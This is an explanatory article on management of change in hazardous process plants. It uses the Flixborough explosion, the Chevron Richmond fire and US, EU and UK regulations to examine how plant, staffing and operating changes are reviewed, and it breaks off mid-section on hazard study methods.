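# Management of change in process safety and the cumulative effect of small modifications

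## The Flixborough explosion and the origin of change review

Management of change (MOC) is the procedure by which the operator of a hazardous plant reviews and authorises a modification before making it. Chemical works and oil refineries around the world use it. It took shape in the mid-1970s, after a run of accidents caused by modifications to sound plants. The best known is the explosion at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in England, on 1 June 1974.

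A hazardous process plant here means one that makes, processes or stores substances that could kill people if they escaped, such as fuels that burn or explode, poisonous gases, and liquids hot enough to flash into vapour. Its designers can show only that it is safe under certain conditions, for example that the pressure in a vessel never exceeds a stated figure, or that liquid never enters it faster than a stated rate. The plant's design basis is the documented set of assumptions and limits under which they judged it safe. Its safe operating limits are the upper and lower bounds within which operators must keep conditions such as temperature, pressure and composition.

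A modification can invalidate a plant's original safety assessment without damaging any equipment. A relief valve, for example, opens automatically when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and its designer sizes it to pass the full flow from the vessel's inlet pipe with every exit shut. If someone later adds a second inlet, the valve is too small whenever both run together, even though it is unchanged and would still pass an inspection. *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* (Kletz, 1976) describes this case. Trevor Kletz was safety adviser to the petrochemicals division of ICI, then a large British chemical company. The example came from a plant whose engineers repeated the original relief valve review a year after start-up and found twelve places where its assumptions no longer held. The start-up team had known about the danger and had tried to check each modification as they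 made it.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, warns in *Plant modification / Change procedures* that a change may affect parts of the plant far from it, so a review has to consider all of them. At Flixborough, the engineers changed one pipe, and relief valves only a few yards away stopped protecting the plant.

### The works and the cracked reactor

Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board jointly owned Nypro (UK), which made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon. In 1972 Nypro completed an extension meant to raise capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year. The new section used a different process, which reacted air with cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol. After the explosion the government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which heard 173 witnesses over 70 days. Nearly every later account relies on the court's report, the Department of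 Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before, so that liquid flowed from one to the next by gravity. They operated at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², about eight and a half atmospheres above the pressure outside. Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C at atmospheric pressure, so only the pressure in the reactors kept it liquid, and a large opening anywhere would have turned much of it to vapour at once. The plant held a great deal of cyclohexane because the liquid leaving the last reactor was still about 94 per cent cyclohexane, which the plant recovered and recycled. Pipes 28 inches across joined the reactors, and each included an expansion bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that compresses lengthwise as hot metal expands. Relief valves would open at 11 kg/cm². The Court found nothing to suggest that the plant, as designed and built,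 posed an unacceptable risk.

On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The next morning the plant manager saw a vertical crack about 6 feet long in the reactor's mild steel outer shell. Metallurgists later traced it to nitrate stress corrosion, in which nitrates crack steel that is under tension. Staff had earlier sprayed the reactor with nitrate-treated cooling water to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane. The stainless steel lining made matters worse by holding the liquid in until the crack had grown very long.

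Managers and engineers met that same morning and decided to remove Reactor 5, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a pipe, and run the remaining five reactors. According to the Department of Employment report, only one person at the meeting, the engineer for that area of the plant, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why Reactor 5 had cracked or had inspected the others. Nobody thought of the connection as more than a "routine plumbing job". The Court cleared everyone of knowingly risking lives, but it had no doubt that the wish to resume production had led them to overlook the hazard.

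### The bypass

The openings were 28 inches across, and the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Because Reactor 6 stood lower than Reactor 4, a straight pipe would not fit. Fitters welded three pieces into a dog-leg and bolted it between the two bellows that had served Reactor 5. Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the working pressure. They did not calculate whether the bent pipe or the bellows would hold, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

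Nobody consulted the British Standard for such piping or the bellows maker's guide, which prohibited connecting two out-of-line bellows with a pipe that lacked adequate support. The area engineer sketched a proper support, fixed to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and the engineer did not insist on it. Four scaffold poles carried the weight of the assembly, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. The Court recorded that the workmanship was good, with accurate dimensions and sound welds.

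The straight-pipe calculation left out the effect of the bends. A fluid at pressure *P* pushes on each end of the pipe with a force *PA*, where *A* is the effective cross-section of the bellows. At working pressure this thrust was about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two thrusts would have acted along the same line, but in the dog-leg they were parallel, one higher than the other by a distance 2*e*, producing a turning moment of *PA* × 2*e* that tended to rotate the whole pipe. The bellows had to resist this moment by taking a sideways, or shear, force *F* at each end. If the centres of the bellows are 2*L* apart, the moments balance when *F* × 2*L* = *PA* × 2*e*, which gives *F* = *PAe*/*L*. Here the shear force was about 2.8 tonnes, whereas bellows in normal service should carry none. The same forces also bent the pipe, most strongly at its welded corners.

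A test to the British Standard would have used water at a pressure above 11 kg/cm², which the Court thought would almost certainly have broken the assembly without causing harm. Nypro's staff tested for leaks, using nitrogen at up to 9 kg/cm². By 4 am on 1 April, four days after the meeting, the plant was running again.

ICI had faced a similar problem two years earlier. According to Kletz, one Sunday in 1972 staff saw vapour coming from a large vessel that separated dust from hot flammable gas. They shut the plant, found a small hole caused by erosion, and checked all the connected pipework for the same damage. The engineering department then worked until ten at night to design a temporary bypass, 36 inches across with two bends, and its supports. The episode took nine days, several more than at Flixborough.

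### The margin that disappeared

The bypass gave no trouble for two months. Many people glanced at it, and one noticed that the pipe seemed to lift slightly off its poles when under pressure, but nobody inspected it closely.

To find out how close the bypass had been to failing, the Court commissioned experiments, which the Department of Employment report describes in an appendix. A full-scale replica at Flixborough held until 9.8 kg/cm², when its bellows suddenly and permanently distorted, an effect engineers call squirm. It did not leak at that point, and it burst at 14.6 kg/cm². In a separate test at Bretby, the pipe alone buckled at 18.5 kg/cm² when cold. Based on these results, the relief valves should have opened before the bypass burst.

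D. E. Newland, a professor at the University of Sheffield, worked out what the experiments had missed. A bellows that squirms also grows in volume, so the vapour behind it does work on the pipe and sets it swinging. If the pipe gathers enough speed, its own momentum carries it on after both bellows have distorted. It folds at the lower corner, in what the Court called jack-knifing, and its two ends rush together at perhaps 40 miles an hour and tear off the bellows. Oddly, soft bellows are safer than stiff ones. They squirm early, at a pressure too low to drive the pipe further, and the replica happened to have soft ones. Newland's estimates for the original assembly, in kg/cm², were these:

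| Temperature | Bellows squirm | Jack-knifing follows, low probability | Even chance | High probability | Relief valves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 8.8 to 10.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11 |
| 160°C | 8.6 to 10.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 11 |

The squirm pressure is given as a range because the stiffness of the bellows is unknown. The assembly had survived two months at 8.8 kg/cm² and 155°C, so its bellows cannot have been at the softest end. Newland did not regard the figures as exact, but all of them are below 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the relief valves were set to open. The valves worked and were set correctly for the plant as first built, but with the bypass in place, the pipe could break before they opened.

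The change also affected the safety of an existing start-up practice. To start the plant, operators filled it with nitrogen to 4 kg/cm², closed the valves on the gas outlet and heated the cyclohexane, which raised the pressure along with the temperature. At least one control technician used to let the pressure rise to about 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm², above the working pressure, before venting the excess. The Court said twice that this was not dangerous in the plant as originally designed, because the relief valves would have relieved any serious excess at 11 kg/cm².

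On 29 May staff shut the plant down to repair a small leak, and early on Saturday 1 June they began restarting it. Nitrogen was short, so nobody wanted to vent more gas than necessary. Late in the morning the pressure reached 9.1 or 9.2 and a technician vented gas to lower it, as usual, while the reactors were still well below their working temperature. The Court thought it quite possible that the pressure returned to that level in the afternoon, this time with Reactors 4 and 6 at about 155°C. The bypass had never operated at that combination of pressure and temperature. It was also warmer than it would have been under the same conditions in April, because workers had since wrapped it in insulation. The rest of what happened in the last shift cannot be recovered, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments and their records.

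The pipe failed, leaving two openings 28 inches across. Within about a minute, at about 4.53 pm, the vapour cloud exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others on the site. Outside the site, police recorded 53 non-fatal casualties, and a first survey counted 1,821 damaged houses. The blast also destroyed the offices, which would have been full on a working day.

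### The 8-inch pipe and other explanations

On Newland's figures, rupture at 9.2 kg/cm² was possible but unlikely, and the Court conceded that a more probable cause, if anyone could find one, would readily displace its explanation. One candidate was an 8-inch pipe just behind the reactors, in which investigators had found a 50-inch split. J. I. Cox, whose firm was advising Nypro, argued that this pipe had burst first. K. Gugan and J. G. Ball, whom Nypro's insurers had engaged, agreed.

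One account of the Flixborough explosion begins with two loose bolts on a valve. Liquid seeped through the joint into the insulation, where tarry residues built up, self-heated and ignited the escaping vapour. A jet of flame from the box around the valve then heated an elbow of the pipe until the steel gave way. The vapour released from the pipe caused a small explosion that knocked down the bypass, which was already close to collapse.

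The Department of Employment report rejects this theory after examining each step. The Court accepted that the bolts had probably been loose. But C. P. M. Sadee of Dutch State Mines tested the residues and found that they did not self-heat below 215°C, and the pipe ran at 155°C. A heat sensor about a foot above the valve and a foot and a half to one side was set to turn on water sprays at 68°C, and such a fire would almost certainly have tripped it. The flame needed the aluminium box to direct it, but the box would have melted, and Gugan agreed under questioning that if flame came out of one gap in the box it would come out of all of them. The elbow also had to fail within about 20 minutes, since staff would have noticed a longer fire. That required at least 925°C, but Gugan estimated that the flame could reach no more than 900°C. No witness gave reliable evidence of hearing or seeing one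 rupture and then another. The fires after the main explosion could easily account for the split.

The number of steps in each explanation decided the matter. The Court's explanation required one improbable event, while the rival theory required a long chain of them, most of which depended on all the earlier ones. The Court compared the rival theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. If ten independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is about one in a thousand, and the Court thought most of the steps in this theory were much less likely than 50%.

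The cause of the rupture is still disputed. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the regulator, HSE, still says that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused it, but does not address the Court's objections. The industrial chemist Ralph King posed a stronger challenge in 1975. He suggested that a separate layer of water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane and boiled, suddenly raising the pressure. Robin Turney, a former technical director of the European Process Safety Centre, described the support for this idea in the 2024 article *Flixborough 50 Years On*. In later laboratory work for HSE, Tim Snee measured a pressure jump of almost 4 bar, enough to exceed the relief valve setting under start-up conditions. Water could plausibly have settled in the reactors because Nypro had switched off their stirrers in late 1973 to save power during a miners' overtime ban, and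 had left them off after seeing no loss of efficiency. Turney nonetheless thought it highly unlikely that anyone would now improve on the Inquiry's conclusions.

This dispute matters less for the control of modifications than its length suggests. Nobody at the Inquiry denied that the bypass rupture was the immediate cause of the main explosion. King, too, thought that a well-designed plant would probably have survived the surge.

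### The other changes, and whether a review would have caught them

The bypass was one of several changes that made the plant different from the one its designers had judged safe. The nitrate-treated water contributed indirectly, by cracking the reactor that the bypass replaced. The start-up habit had been harmless before the bypass was installed, and a reviewer in 1973 would have been right to approve it. The company had also lost the person most likely to see what was wrong with the pipe.

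Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, left early in 1974, and the post was still empty in June. An engineer whose qualifications were mainly electrical coordinated the department in the meantime. The Court thought Nypro should not have asked this of someone without the right qualifications, even briefly. The company had recognised the weakness and told its engineers to call J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer from the Coal Board's side, if they had problems. Nobody called about the bypass, because nobody saw a problem. Hughes told the Court that, if asked, he would have kept the plant shut until staff had explained the crack and inspected the other reactors. That would have taken several days, and according to the Department of Employment report, the Court believed, but was not certain, that somebody would have noticed at least some of the faults in the pipe in that time.

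The senior managers were chemical engineers. One chemical engineer told Chemistry World that the fluid mechanics he learned had left out the forces on pipe bends, which were considered a subject for mechanical engineers. Kletz wrote of the men who built the bypass that "they did not know what they did not know". This is a strong argument for compulsory review, because asking people to seek advice on difficult modifications only helps if they can tell which ones are difficult.

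Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, thought that a formal review of the pipe, together with proper design standards, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He was much less confident that today's procedures would have dealt with the works engineer's vacancy. A planned reorganisation usually has a written proposal that can be reviewed, but the works engineer simply resigned, and that "would not necessarily trigger a MOC review". Turney concluded that a company needs enough qualified staff to cover for any one absent person, which is more a matter of staffing than of procedure. In the 2024 article, he was somewhat more hopeful, arguing that if Nypro had listed the posts on which safety depended, the need for a qualified mechanical engineer would have stood out.

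Practice in managing organisational change seems to have improved slowly. In *Managing the Risks of Change*, Brazier (2006) noted that the industry understood the systems for managing changes in people and organisation less well than those for equipment. Eighteen years later, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the chemical engineer Richard Mundy still found companies applying these systems inconsistently. Mundy also had doubts about the cooling water. Spraying water on a leak does not look like a modification, and even if someone had sent it for review, the reviewers would have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what nitrates do to steel. A review would therefore most clearly have stopped the bypass, while the case is weaker for the water and weaker still for the resignation.

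### From recommendation to requirement

The Court's main recommendation, in April 1975, was that companies should design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also asked that a competent person inspect and test any significantly modified pressure system before it went back into use. The Court wrote that the disaster came from a coincidence of unlikely errors, and that such a combination was "very unlikely ever to be repeated".

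Kletz's collection of incidents includes one in which engineers replaced a fouled heat exchanger with an unsupported 20-inch pipe, which imposed a sideways thrust on bellows that could not withstand it. The engineer in charge had not consulted the piping specialists because this pipe, unlike the one at Flixborough, was straight. A senior colleague happened to walk round the plant a few days before start-up and questioned the design.

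Harold Walker, the minister who presented the Court's report to Parliament on 12 May 1975, said he was astonished that pressurised processes like Nypro's were apparently under no statutory control (Hansard, 1975). Engineers acted before legislators did, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers began publishing the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* after the explosion. Its first issue carried an article entitled "Are your plant modifications safe?", which Turney identified as the first reference to the importance of a robust change procedure. The article called for a formal system covering even minor modifications and changes in operating conditions, with a thorough HAZOP for each. A HAZOP is a team study that tests every part of a plant against guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse".

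ICI's petrochemicals division discussed the same question almost weekly for much of 1975, and by January 1976 it required a competent manager and an engineer to authorise every modification in writing, however cheap or temporary. Kletz disagreed with the *Bulletin* about using a full HAZOP for small modifications. He thought it was too cumbersome, since nobody could assemble a team for each one, and ICI used a short assessment form instead. Deciding how much scrutiny a small change deserves has been a difficulty in change review ever since.

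Legal requirements followed over the next two decades. In 1982 the European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial hazards, Directive 82/501/EEC, known as the Seveso Directive after the Italian town where a chemical release in 1976 contaminated almost 2,000 hectares. Williams (1992) traced the policy behind it to that accident and earlier ones at Feyzin in France and Beek in the Netherlands, while OSHA (1992), the American workplace safety regulator, named Flixborough alongside Seveso. European governments have since revised the directive, and the current version took effect in 2015. In the United States, OSHA published its own process safety rule on 24 February 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996 with a rule to protect people off site.

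Regulators cited several explosions, so change review can't be credited to Flixborough alone, but Flixborough is still the one engineers cite when they discuss modifications. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) used it to explain a later failure of some temporary piping for a pressure gauge. Like the Flixborough piping, this piping was poorly supported and fell short of engineering standards. Nobody had carried out a management of change (MOC) review before installing it.

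## What counts as a change that needs review

Nypro's managers thought of the bypass as plumbing, so a rule that covered only changes they considered hazardous would not have applied to it. The American rule avoids depending on that judgement by covering almost every change and exempting only replacements in kind.

The US process safety standard, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, 29 CFR 1910.119), requires employers in paragraph (l) to have written procedures for managing change. These procedures must cover changes to a covered process's chemicals, equipment, technology and operating procedures, as well as changes to surrounding facilities that would affect the process. Only "replacements in kind" are exempt. Before making any other change, the employer must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, among other things. The paragraph sets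 no minimum cost or size for a change, and it includes temporary changes.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes a matching duty under 40 CFR 68.75 to protect people outside the site. The text, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, is almost identical to OSHA's. About 11,500 sites come under EPA's accident prevention programme, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, though the smaller and simpler ones have lighter duties.

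Both rules apply only to certain processes. OSHA's rule covers a process that involves at least a listed quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It excludes retail sites, oil and gas drilling, normally unoccupied remote sites, and some flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks. Within a covered process, the rule applies well beyond the item someone wants to alter, because OSHA counts connected vessels as a single process, along with separate vessels close enough to be involved in the same release.

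An appendix to the rule, offered as nonbinding guidance, shows more clearly how much can count as a change. Its examples, several of which don't alter pipes or vessels, include a different production rate, a new catalyst, an experiment, a revised computer program, an altered alarm, and working around unavailable equipment.

### Replacement in kind

OSHA defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Looking identical to the old part is therefore not enough, and a valve from a different maker can qualify even if it looks nothing like the one it replaces.

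In a centrifugal pump, for example, a spinning wheel called an impeller throws liquid outwards and so raises its pressure. Makers sell the same casing with impellers of several diameters, and an engineer who wants less pressure can have a machinist trim the impeller. At a given speed, the flow varies roughly in proportion to the impeller's diameter, the pressure rise to the square of the diameter, and the power to its cube.

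Suppose an engineer had a pump's impeller trimmed from 10 inches to 9, so that the pump could add at most 8.1 bar. Liquid enters the pump at 1 bar, so the pressure downstream could never exceed 9.1 bar. The pipe there can take 10 bar, so the designers saw no need for a relief valve. Years later the pump wears out, and a fitter orders the same model from the same maker. The new pump bolts straight on, but it has a full 10-inch impeller. It can add 8.1 × (10/9)² = 10 bar, so if an operator closes a valve downstream, the pressure in the pipe can reach 11 bar. The new pump also delivers about 11 per cent more flow, which may be too much for a relief valve further along, and draws about 37 per cent more power, which may overload the motor.

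Whether this pump needs a review depends on what the written specification includes. If it includes a 9-inch impeller, the new pump does not meet it, and the exemption for replacements in kind does not apply. If the data sheet lists only the maker and model number, the new pump matches it, and the fitter will reasonably conclude that there is nothing to review. OSHA requires employers to update their process safety information whenever a change affects it, but applying the exemption correctly to this year's pump still depends on whether someone recorded the trimming of the last one's impeller, perhaps twenty years ago.

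The exemption is still necessary because a large plant replaces gaskets, bolts, gauges and valves all the time, and few sites could review each replacement. But replacements in kind aren't reviewed, so whoever orders or fits the part decides whether it counts as one.

### The European and British duty

The European Union's Seveso III Directive (2012) sets two thresholds for reviewing changes. Operators must have procedures for planning modifications to installations, processes and storage, as part of their safety management system. The directive does not define replacement in kind, so operators largely decide what those procedures cover. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must also review its safety documents, update them where necessary, and inform the regulator before making the modification. At larger sites, these documents include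 a safety report, in which the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the major hazards and taken the necessary measures against them.

Britain put both duties into the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) and kept them after leaving the EU. COMAH also gives operators a general duty to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, so they can't defend a bad modification merely by showing that it fell outside the change procedure.

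OSHA's definition is easier to apply in a workshop, because a fitter only has to compare a part with a document. Under the European approach, the operator must judge whether a modification could have significant consequences, which requires having already thought about what it might do. The people who installed the Flixborough bypass would have said it could not have such consequences. The advantage of the European approach is that the regulator hears about the biggest changes in advance. OSHA's rule requires no notice of individual changes, so an inspector may see them only afterwards, in the files.

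### American rulemaking in late 2026

American regulators have been rewriting the rules around change review, but not the test for which changes need it. In February 2026, EPA proposed to undo much of a 2024 rule that had tightened its accident prevention programme. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), lists every section EPA would amend, and section 68.75, which contains that test, is not among them.

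Some of the other amendments matter for change review. EPA would keep the requirement that process safety information be "up to date", which makes the replacement-in-kind exemption workable. It would no longer require the team doing a plant's process hazard analysis (PHA), the structured study of what could go wrong, to look for gaps between the engineering standards the plant was built to and current ones. It would also withdraw provisions on employees' authority to stop work. EPA estimates that the whole package would save $235 million to $242 million a year. It justifies the package partly by the lack of specific data showing that the provisions reduce accidents.

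EPA extended the comment period to 11 May 2026. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in *RMP Rulemaking Redux* that the agency expected to publish a final rule in late 2026.

OSHA has been considering a revision of its own standard for years. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* lists the revision among the agency's long-term actions in July 2026. According to the law firm Orr & Reno, that category covers work on which OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action within twelve months. Paragraph (l) is therefore likely to keep its 1992 wording.

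California has its own stricter rule for oil refineries, which requires additional analysis on top of the ordinary review for a "major change." The state has proposed amending the definition of a major change (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2025), and the department scheduled a hearing for 15 January 2026 in its *Notice of Public Hearing*.

### Changes in staff and organisation

Paragraph (l) mentions chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not people. An employer could therefore conclude that halving the maintenance department does not require review under the change procedure.

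*Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement programs to its regional administrators, discusses how the rule applies to changes in organisation, staffing and policy. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, written for human resources managers by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, lists mergers, acquisitions, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions as possible triggers for review. Its author was willing to bet that fewer than one in ten safety and HR professionals had read the memorandum.

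Fairfax stated that the memorandum neither added to nor modified the types of change that need review under paragraph (l), and that it aimed to make inspectors more aware of where such changes come from. An organisational change therefore needs review only if it affects something already on that paragraph's list. For example, if a refinery's emergency shutdown procedure needs one person at each of four valves, cutting the night shift from four operators to three changes the procedure and needs a review. Such an effect is much harder to show when a less experienced engineer replaces an experienced one, because the written procedures can stay the same.

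The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, it recommended that OSHA amend the standard itself to cover organisational change. When OSHA offered the memorandum instead, the CSB objected that this was "a much less permanent policy change". It was also concerned that an employer who contested a citation might win by arguing that the standard had not given fair warning of what it required. In a notice above the memorandum on its website, OSHA states that its interpretations cannot create additional obligations for employers, which lends some support to that concern.

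Since 2017, California law has required refineries to maintain written procedures for managing organisational change, as the California Department of Industrial Relations announced that year. The rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, requires a team to assess a change before the refinery reduces staffing levels, lowers the classification of employees, alters the length of shifts, or increases employees' responsibilities by 15 per cent or more. This requirement covers changes that last longer than 90 days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response.

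Britain relies mainly on guidance. In a 2003 information sheet on organisational change and major accident hazards, HSE advised companies to plan such changes as systematically as they plan changes to plant. It also told them to assess the risks of the transition separately from those of the new arrangement. This is useful advice because a reorganisation can leave a control room short of trained people for six months even if the final arrangement is safe.

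All of these work best when a change starts with a decision. If a manager plans to cut a shift, a team can assess the proposal before it takes effect. Nypro's vacancy began with a resignation, so there was no proposal to assess. California's 90-day provision comes closest to covering such cases, but a company still trying to fill a post has not clearly decided to reduce its staffing. A company that keeps a list of safety-critical posts, as Turney suggested, could address this by treating a vacancy in any of them as a temporary change, with a deadline and a named stand-in.

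### Operating limits as a trigger

Conditions in a plant vary from hour to hour, and operators could not do their jobs if every adjustment needed approval. OSHA's rule therefore requires employers to record the safe operating limits of each process. According to the guidance in the appendix, operators should be free to adjust the process within these limits, but operating outside them requires review and approval under the change procedure.

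This arrangement makes sense if the limits mark where danger begins. A vessel built for 10 bar is about as safe at 8 as at 7. Someone has already studied the whole range, so moving within it involves nothing new.

Using permitted limits to decide what needs review is much less reliable where damage builds up over time. Corrosion thins a pipe, and the total loss depends on every condition the pipe has been exposed to. If a pipe has 4 mm of metal to spare and loses 0.1 mm a year, it will last 40 years. If the liquid slowly becomes more corrosive and the loss doubles to 0.2 mm a year, a new pipe would last only 20. The composition might never leave its permitted range, in which case nothing would prompt a review, and the inspection schedule might still assume the old rate.

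Something similar happened at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012, when an 8-inch pipe ruptured in the unit that separates crude oil into fractions by boiling point. The pipe carried a light gas oil known as the 4-sidecut, because it came off the side of the distillation column at the fourth draw point. The oil was at about 340°C, and the escaping vapour engulfed 19 employees before it caught fire. All survived, six with minor injuries. Smoke spread over the surrounding district, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

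The Chemical Safety Board traced the rupture to sulfidation, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually eat away the pipe wall. Near the break, the wall was thinner than a dime. In its 2013 interim report, the board found that the sulfur content of the refinery's blended crude feed had increased significantly over time but had stayed below the total sulfur figure in the unit's design basis. The board thought this had probably increased the rate of corrosion in the 4-sidecut line.

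The sulfur limit therefore never gave anyone a reason to start a review. A strict reader of OSHA's rule could argue that the refinery needed one anyway, because the appendix lists raw materials among the sources of change. But a refinery blends crude from many fields, and each cargo differs slightly from the one before, so it is hard to identify the delivery at which the raw material changed.

The limit was also set on the wrong quantity, total sulfur in the feed to the whole unit. The rate of sulfidation at any one spot depends on the kinds of sulfur compound present, the temperature and the steel. At Richmond the steel mattered most. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to sixteen times as fast as steel with more, according to the board, and the 52-inch length of pipe that failed contained almost no silicon. Chevron's inspectors measured the line at fixed points, mainly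 on elbows and other fittings, and none was on that length.

The steel is also an awkward case for the definition of replacement in kind. Because the pipe specification set no minimum for silicon, two lengths could both meet it, and so count as equivalent, even though one would wear out many years before the other. A fitter could not have told them apart by looking at them or by checking the paperwork.

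The case suggests that a process can move a long way from its earlier condition without ever triggering a review. It is weaker evidence that a review would have prevented the fire. Reviewing the rising sulfur would have given corrosion specialists an occasion to ask which pipes were most at risk, but Chevron's specialists already knew about low-silicon steel. In 2009 they had recommended that the company's refineries inspect every component of the piping most at risk from sulfidation, and the Richmond refinery had not done this for the 4-sidecut line.

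### Where to set the threshold

A company can catch more changes by widening its definition of a change, as the American rule does. But each additional form takes up the time of a limited number of engineers, and most of the forms concern changes that would never have hurt anyone. Reviewers with two hundred forms to read will read each one less carefully. The people who submit the forms also adapt. A supervisor who has to wait three weeks for permission to move a gauge has a good reason to call the change a replacement in kind, call the job a repair, or do the work on a Saturday without permission.

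A higher threshold reduces the number of reviews, but it lets through changes that are small by the measure used and still hazardous. Anyone can apply a cost threshold, but the Flixborough bypass would easily have fallen below one. ICI's 1976 procedure avoided this problem by setting no minimum cost for review.

The usual approach is to review every change but vary the depth of the review. Kletz favoured this approach, and OSHA's appendix follows it. The appendix suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, provided that others who are affected are told. A more complex or significant change may call for a formal hazard study, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The binding part of the rule also sets a threshold, requiring employers to carry out a pre-startup safety review of a modified plant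 only if the modification is significant enough to alter the process safety information. California's "major change" and Europe's "significant consequences" are similar thresholds.

Grading changes saves staff time but can let dangerous ones through without a full review. For example, a hypothetical site makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them dangerous. If every change gets a team study that takes 30 hours of staff time, the studies take 30,000 hours a year, or about 17 full-time staff. If one engineer instead spends half an hour on each change and sends 100 of them for a team study, the total falls to 3,500 hours, or about two full-time staff. But if the engineer misjudges one in ten of the dangerous changes, two go ahead each year after only half an hour's review, and improving the team study would not catch them.

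So grading makes a low threshold practical by moving the hard decision to the first half-hour. "Minor and well understood" fairly describes how Nypro's managers saw their bypass. On a better screening form, the engineer would record whether the change alters a pressure, a flow, a material, a pipe support or the route to a relief valve, instead of judging whether it is minor. Any yes would send the proposal to specialists. The engineer would need to know only what is physically different, without having to recognise the danger. An engineer filling in such a form would be unlikely to miss the bends in Nypro's bypass pipe, which ran between two bellows.

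However good the form, someone has to fill it in. The sulfur in Richmond's crude rose without anyone proposing that it should.

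## How a proposed change is reviewed, authorised and closed out

Suppose an engineer wants to add a second isolation valve to a pipe that carries liquid propane from a process vessel to a pump 30 metres away. Staff shut isolation valves to cut off equipment. The existing valve is beside the pump, and one at the vessel would let fitters repair the pipe without first emptying the vessel. The site has hundreds of valves of this type, and fitting one more takes about a day.

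The new valve also creates a hazard. Until now, liquid in the pipe could expand back into the vessel, which has a relief valve. If someone shuts both valves on a full pipe, the trapped liquid has no room to expand when the sun warms it. The pressure can then rise by several bar per degree, enough to eventually burst the pipe, even if both valves work perfectly. The review should identify this hazard before anyone cuts into the pipe.

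### The request and the five considerations

The engineer starts by filling in a change request. According to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, the reviewers are normally independent of the person who made the request. They can approve, amend or reject it, and final approval often comes from someone outside the review team. The form becomes the main record of the change. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, an appendix to the American rule, suggests that the form include the purpose of the change, the drawings and procedures that will need correcting, and the duration if the change is temporary.

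An accurate change request can still mislead reviewers if it describes only the hardware. If the request is "Fit isolation valve at vessel outlet", reviewers also need to know that fitters will sometimes shut both valves, and whether they will drain the pipe first.

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists five considerations that an employer's procedures must address before any change:

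| Consideration | What it means for the propane valve |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the site needs the valve, and whether its material and pressure rating suit liquid propane |
| Impact on safety and health | What happens if someone shuts it at the wrong time, or shuts both valves on a full pipe |
| Modifications to operating procedures | The order in which staff should shut the valves and drain the pipe |
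| Necessary time period | Whether the valve is permanent and, if not, when it must come out |
| Authorisation requirements | Who may approve the valve |

The rule does not specify a method for addressing any of these, so the quality of a review depends largely on the company's procedure and the people who carry it out.

### Screening and technical basis

The engineer leading the job usually then decides which specialists need to see the request. *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* (Olsen, 2022) describes a change review as many separate reviews by specialists in piping, pumps, corrosion, electrical equipment and so on. A small change needs only a few of these reviews, which are listed in the screening record.

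If the screener overlooks a specialism, no one from that specialism reviews the change. For the propane valve, the engineer will think of a piping specialist but may not think of whoever looks after relief valves, because the job doesn't involve one. Olsen, a process safety consultant, recommends a separate screening form for process safety, signed by an experienced practitioner, because the need for a process safety review is often hard to see.

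The chosen specialists then check the technical basis and record their calculations and specifications. They may answer too narrow a question, as Nypro's staff did when they calculated the strength of a straight pipe but installed a bent one. A general engineer may also lack recent knowledge. Olsen gives the example of a plant engineer, a licensed mechanical engineer, who was temporarily replacing a section of pipe using a proprietary connector. The engineer still sent the design to the company's mechanical engineering group, which knew the restrictions on the connector and had recently learned more about how long it could safely stay in service.

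### The hazard study and its boundary

Reviewers usually choose between three ways of looking for hazards. The quickest is a checklist of questions drawn from past experience, which one person can answer in minutes. It will catch the trapped propane only if it includes a question about trapped liquid.

In a what-if study, a small team thinks up things that could go wrong and works out the consequences. The team can find hazards that are missing from the checklist, but only if someone thinks to ask a question such as "What if both valves are shut?"

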